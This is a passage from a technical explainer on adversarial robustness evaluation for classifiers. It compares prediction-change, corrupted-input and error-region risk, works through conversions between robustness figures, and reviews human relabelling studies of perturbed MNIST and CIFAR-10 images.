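where Φ is again the normal distribution function. The formula comes from the worst case. Among all classifiers that give the label with probability p around x, the one that loses probability fastest when x moves has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. Moving x by r towards that boundary lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than R. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64 if p = 0.9 and 1.16 if p = 0.99. Developers can only estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, so they use a cautious lower limit for it, and the certificate then holds with a stated confidence instead of certainty.

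This formula does not include the correct label. The certified radius guarantees only that h(x') = h(x) for every x' within that radius of x, so it is a prediction-change measure. A misclassified image can therefore have a large certified radius.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test points that h labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least r. At these points h gives the true label of x throughout the ball, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on 1 − CI risk. Reporting it alongside the share of all test points with a certified radius of at least r reveals some of the errors that PC ignores. Suppose that share is 60% and the certified accuracy is 57%. Then on 3% of the test points, h is wrong and no permitted perturbation changes its prediction. The PC risk is at most 40%, the CI risk is at most 43%, and the CI risk exceeds the PC risk by at least 3 points.

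Formal verification tools check one point at a time. Given x, a budget r and a label ℓ, they check whether the ball of radius r around x contains an x' with h(x') ≠ ℓ. This is a PC query if the user sets ℓ to h(x), and a CI query if the user sets ℓ to the data set's label. The answers can differ only when h mislabels x. Wang and colleagues observe that measures for individual points usually follow PC, while the adversarial accuracy of a whole network follows CI. A researcher who verifies each test point against the network's own output and publishes the share that pass has therefore measured 1 − PC risk, even if they call it robust accuracy.

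Answering such a query exactly is NP-hard for the usual distance limits, even for networks with a single layer. Faster tools check a condition that is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so a point that fails the check may still be robust. Mu and Lim point out that a large gap often remains between the lower bound from certificates and the upper bound from attacks. They also warn that ranking models by attack results may not match ranking them by true robustness, because how well an attack works can depend on the model, particularly if developers trained it against similar attacks.

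Other evaluations measure how often a random perturbation causes an error, rather than whether any permitted perturbation can. Wang and colleagues propose this for settings without an adversary, such as medical images with random noise. One network may resist every permitted perturbation on 80% of the images but often fail under random noise on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if an adversary could cause errors on far more of its images. The percentage of random perturbations withstood is not comparable with robust accuracy, although both measures compare the network's output with the true label of x.

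### Converting one figure into another

Suppose a classifier labels 93% of test images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 70%. If the attack found an adversarial example for every image that has one, the other common figures can be calculated from these two.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard risk μ | 100 − 93 | 7% |
| CI risk | 100 − 70 | 30% |
| CI risk in excess of μ | 93 − 70 | 23 points |
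| Attack success rate among initially correct points | 23/93 | 24.7% |
| PC risk | between CI risk − μ and CI risk | 23% to 30% |

The PC risk is a range because the two robustness figures do not show how many of the 7% of images initially misclassified are stable. To find the exact value, the evaluator would also have to attack those images and record whether the prediction changes. This requires no new labels, but it would not change a benchmark's robustness score, since those images already count as failures.

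If the attack missed some vulnerable images, the CI risk is higher than 30% and the upper limit on PC risk no longer holds. The lower limit of 23% on PC risk still holds, because every success the attack found is a real change of prediction.

Papers that report attack success rates use different denominators. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, for example, count only initially correct images, which gives 24.7% here. Dividing the same 23 points by all the images gives 23%, and counting initial errors as successes gives 30%. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives robustness figures of 75.3%, 77% and 70% for the same experiment. Mu and Lim define an "adversarial attack failure rate" that does not require the model to label x correctly. If the attack program skips images that the model already mislabels, those images count as failed attacks and the rate is 77%.

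The denominator can also change a ranking. In 2021 the first and third CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench had these results:

| Model in 2021 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success among initially correct points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.23% | 66.56% | 27.8% |
| Third | 88.50% | 64.58% | 27.0% |

The third model is worse on both unperturbed and attacked images, yet it has the lower attack success rate. The calculation excludes the additional images it misclassifies before any attack, and many of those might have been easy to attack.

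More recent models are close to the 93/70 example. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2023 WideResNet-70-16 with 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised robust accuracy to 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy, by choosing network size and the amount of artificial training data more efficiently.

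| Model | CI risk | Attack success among initially correct points | PC risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 29.3% | 24.2% | 22.6% to 29.3% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 26.3% | 21.3% | 20.0% to 26.3% |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 24.7% | 19.6% | 18.3% to 24.7% |

The PC ranges overlap, so these results do not establish which of the three models has the most stable predictions.

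Clean error also matters in itself. Bunzel found that the 98 CIFAR-10 models had an average clean accuracy of 87.49%, about 7.6 points below ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. Papers on robust training rarely report this comparison. The models' average robust accuracy was 53.44%, so their average CI risk was 46.6% and their average PC risk was between 34.1% and 46.6%. The choice between PC and CI can therefore change the result for a typical model on the leaderboard by as much as 12.5 points.

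A classifier with 93% standard accuracy and 70% robust accuracy has a corrupted-input (CI) risk of 30%. Its error-region (ER) and strong risks depend on τ, the share of images whose true label the adversary can change. The ER risk is within τ of the CI risk, so it is between 30% − τ and 30% + τ. The strong risk is between 30% − τ and 30%. Neither can be below the standard risk of 7%. If τ is 1%, all three risks are practically equal, but if τ is 20%, the ER risk could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

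### Digits that people read differently

Estimating τ requires altering images within the budget and asking people what the results show. Tramèr and colleagues did this in 2020 with handwritten digits from MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly shifted and rotated training images of other digits and picked the one closest to the test digit. It then moved the test digit towards that image as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

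Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new digit.

| Permitted change | Method | Share of digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | Program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | By hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | By hand | 88% |
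| Any change to a small number of pixels | Program | 55% |

In the last row, the successful alterations changed a median of 25 of the 784 pixels. These percentages are lower bounds on τ, apart from sampling error, as the difference between the program and the hand edits at 0.4 shows. A better search can only find more digits whose label can change, just as a better attack can only lower robust accuracy.

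Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits the program had altered, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as one would expect from the certificate. Its labels matched the labels people gave the altered digits only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, its labels matched people's 12% of the time.

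The certificate is correct, but the risk it limits to 13% is CI risk. PC risk cannot be higher than that. Since the ER and PC risks must add up to at least τ, a low CI risk practically guarantees a high ER risk at this budget. With τ at 88%, the ER risk is at least 75%. The measured disagreement on the hand-altered digits is higher, at 88%.

Other networks showed the same conflict. One defence had a robust accuracy of 60% at a perturbation budget of 0.4 when its developers attacked it in the usual way. On digits that had been altered within that budget so that people labelled them differently, its labels matched people's only 8% of the time, compared with 51% for an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks trained against larger perturbations matched people's labels on such digits less often. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data helped, but networks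 trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one.

These budgets are large, since a change of 0.4 is 40% of the range from black to white, compared with 3% for the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks could withstand perturbations of this size. Their results show how far CI and ER risk can diverge, but don't provide a value of τ for photographs at 8/255.

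### Distances between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues studied the question without having anyone label altered images. For each image in four data sets, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

| Data set | Usual budget | Between training images | From test to training images |
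|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

A few faulty images, such as duplicates with conflicting labels in SVHN, were excluded before the minimum distances between images of different classes were calculated. All the remaining distances are more than twice the usual perturbation budget, so the balls of allowed perturbations around images of different classes do not overlap.

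This rules out one explanation for low robust accuracy. If examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, any point within r of one example is at least r from every example of another class. A classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest class then has a CI risk of 0 on those examples, provided it breaks ties correctly. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods, not the data, cause the conflict between accuracy and robustness in practice. They acknowledge that they measured only the sampled images, and that classes could lie closer together in a larger sample.

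These distances show that a low CI risk is achievable, but not that τ is small. The nearest MNIST training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 around them do not overlap. Yet Tramèr and colleagues changed the true label of 21% to 26% of digits at that budget. The altered digits are readable images that happen not to occur in the data set. A classifier with zero CI risk at 0.3 would give all of them their original labels, so its ER risk would be at least about 21%. Relabelling the altered images is therefore necessary to judge whether a low CI risk is desirable.

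### Photographs at the benchmark's own budget

In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues examined the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the originals.

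An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images "deceptive" because they seem to show an object of another class. The rest were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

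The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, and the deceptive ones about 2.8%. Both figures are only rough guides to τ.

- AutoAttack searched for images that would fool the network. A search for images that change people's answers might find many more, including among the 7,371 images on which AutoAttack failed.
- Some of the original photographs were hard to recognise. The people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly and did about 25% better on the originals, so they also got more than a tenth of the originals wrong. The attack did not cause all 727 failures.
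- An ambiguous image may have no true label at all. Whether it belongs in τ depends on whether "no clear object" counts as a label.
- All three people belonged to the research team, and Bartoldson and colleagues call the study small.

For the 93/70 classifier, the ER risk would be between about 27% and 33% if τ were 2.8%, and between about 23% and 37% if τ were 7.3%. The strong risk has the same lower limits and cannot exceed 30%.

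The deceptive images also reverse some of the benchmark's results. If most people's answer defines c(x'), the network classifies these images correctly, just as it would be correct to read the forged cheque as a 7. The attacks then succeed only under CI and PC, though another perturbation of the same photograph might still succeed under the other definitions.

If people labelled all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately fitted formulas to hundreds of training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power developers used. The two estimates support each other, but both are uncertain. The formulas extrapolate far beyond the training runs, and the people saw images designed to fool a network, so they could be less accurate against an attack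 aimed at them. Still, a classifier could reach 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 only by giving the original label even where people no longer see that object.

There is little more recent evidence on relabelling at this budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture where the audience saw two images attacked at 8/255 and chose from a short list of classes. They picked the attack's target label, as the network had. The paper presents this as a challenge to the assumption behind the benchmark, but two images are too few to estimate how often attacks at this budget change the label people choose.

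Other studies asked people different questions. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people noticed perturbations of size 8/255 in more than 80% of images. Someone can notice that a picture of a horse looks odd and still call it a horse, so this rate does not measure τ. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) overlaid geometric masks on photographs and asked six people to sort them into ten classes. They were right more than 93% of the time at every difficulty level. This is a useful check that the original labels still applied to the masked photographs, but it does not cover small pixel changes.

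Reznik and Sipper (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two classes for each image. All four classifiers in the main comparison predicted people's choices better than chance, but less well than the majority choice of other participants did. The images are not perturbations of given photographs, so they have no budget and can't be used to estimate τ. But they show that a classifier can score well on CI robustness and still classify unusual images differently from people. ER risk would count such disagreements if the images were within the budget.

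### One word in a review

In text, a small edit can change the correct answer. Deleting "never" from "this film is never dull" turns praise into a complaint. Suppose an evaluation of a sentiment classifier lets the adversary delete any one word and keeps the label of the original review. The corrupted-input definition requires the answer "positive" for the shortened review, while the error-region definition requires "negative".

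Tramèr and colleagues mention 2019 work in which Kaushik and colleagues asked people to change a document's meaning by editing as little of it as possible. The editors could use as many words as they needed, so the exercise gives no τ for a fixed number of words. But it shows why limiting the number of edited words does not preserve a text's label the way a very small pixel limit usually preserves a photograph's. An evaluator can reduce the problem by permitting only certain edits, such as misspellings that leave a word recognisable.

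### Changing the test instead of the definition

Two proposals are meant to make the original label valid for more of the perturbed images, which would bring CI risk closer to ER and strong risk. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing from the test set the images that AutoAttack can make invalid. Without these 727 images, the robust accuracy of their model rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated average for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. However, people identified the invalid images by looking at attacks on one network. An attack on another network would produce different images, which someone would also have to check.

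*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* instead changes which perturbations are permitted. As in the goldfinch example, a limit on size alone cannot separate noise or blur that preserves the true label from an equally large change that alters it. For each direction in which a large enough step from x would change the true label, the paper divides the distance a perturbation moves x in that direction by the distance to the class boundary in the same direction. The largest of these ratios is the perturbation's threat, and the evaluator permits only perturbations whose threat is below a chosen limit.

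Noise and blur can then be large, because they mostly do not move an image towards another class. Nobody knows the true boundaries, so the method estimates the unsafe directions from training images with other labels. How well it keeps τ low depends on how well those images represent the ways the true label can change.

### What a report should state

Four pieces of information allow a reader to compare a robustness figure with others.

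- The reference label: whether an attack succeeds when the output differs from h(x), from the data set's label for x, or from a new label for x'.
- The denominator: whether the percentage covers all test points or only those that the model initially labelled correctly.
- The clean error on the same test points.
- An estimate of τ at the budget used, with the method behind it.

The report also has to name the budget, the attack or certificate, and the data. Wang and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 result with adversarial accuracy of 97% on the training images and 47% on the test images.

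Clean error and the denominator are easy to report because every evaluation already produces them. Estimating τ takes more work. The evaluator can draw a random sample of test images, search within the budget for versions that look like another class, and show these to several people, mixed with unaltered images. People's answers on the unaltered images show how often they disagree with the data set's labels anyway. The search should aim to change people's answers, because images designed to fool the classifier may miss many possible label changes.

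If people check 300 altered images and change none of the labels, the evaluator can be 95% confident that this search would change fewer than about 1% of labels in the whole data set. A more skilful search might change more, so even a careful study mainly provides a lower bound on τ. The report should therefore describe how hard the evaluator searched, as it would for an attack.

A full report on the 93/70 classifier might state that the model mislabels 7% of 10,000 unperturbed test images. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, its output differs from the data set's label on 30% of all the images, including those it mislabels without the attack. The attack succeeds on 24.7% of the images that the model first labelled correctly. If people also gave new labels to 6 of 300 deliberately altered images, the report would add that τ is probably at least about 2%. If τ is 2%, the ER risk is between 28% and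 32%.
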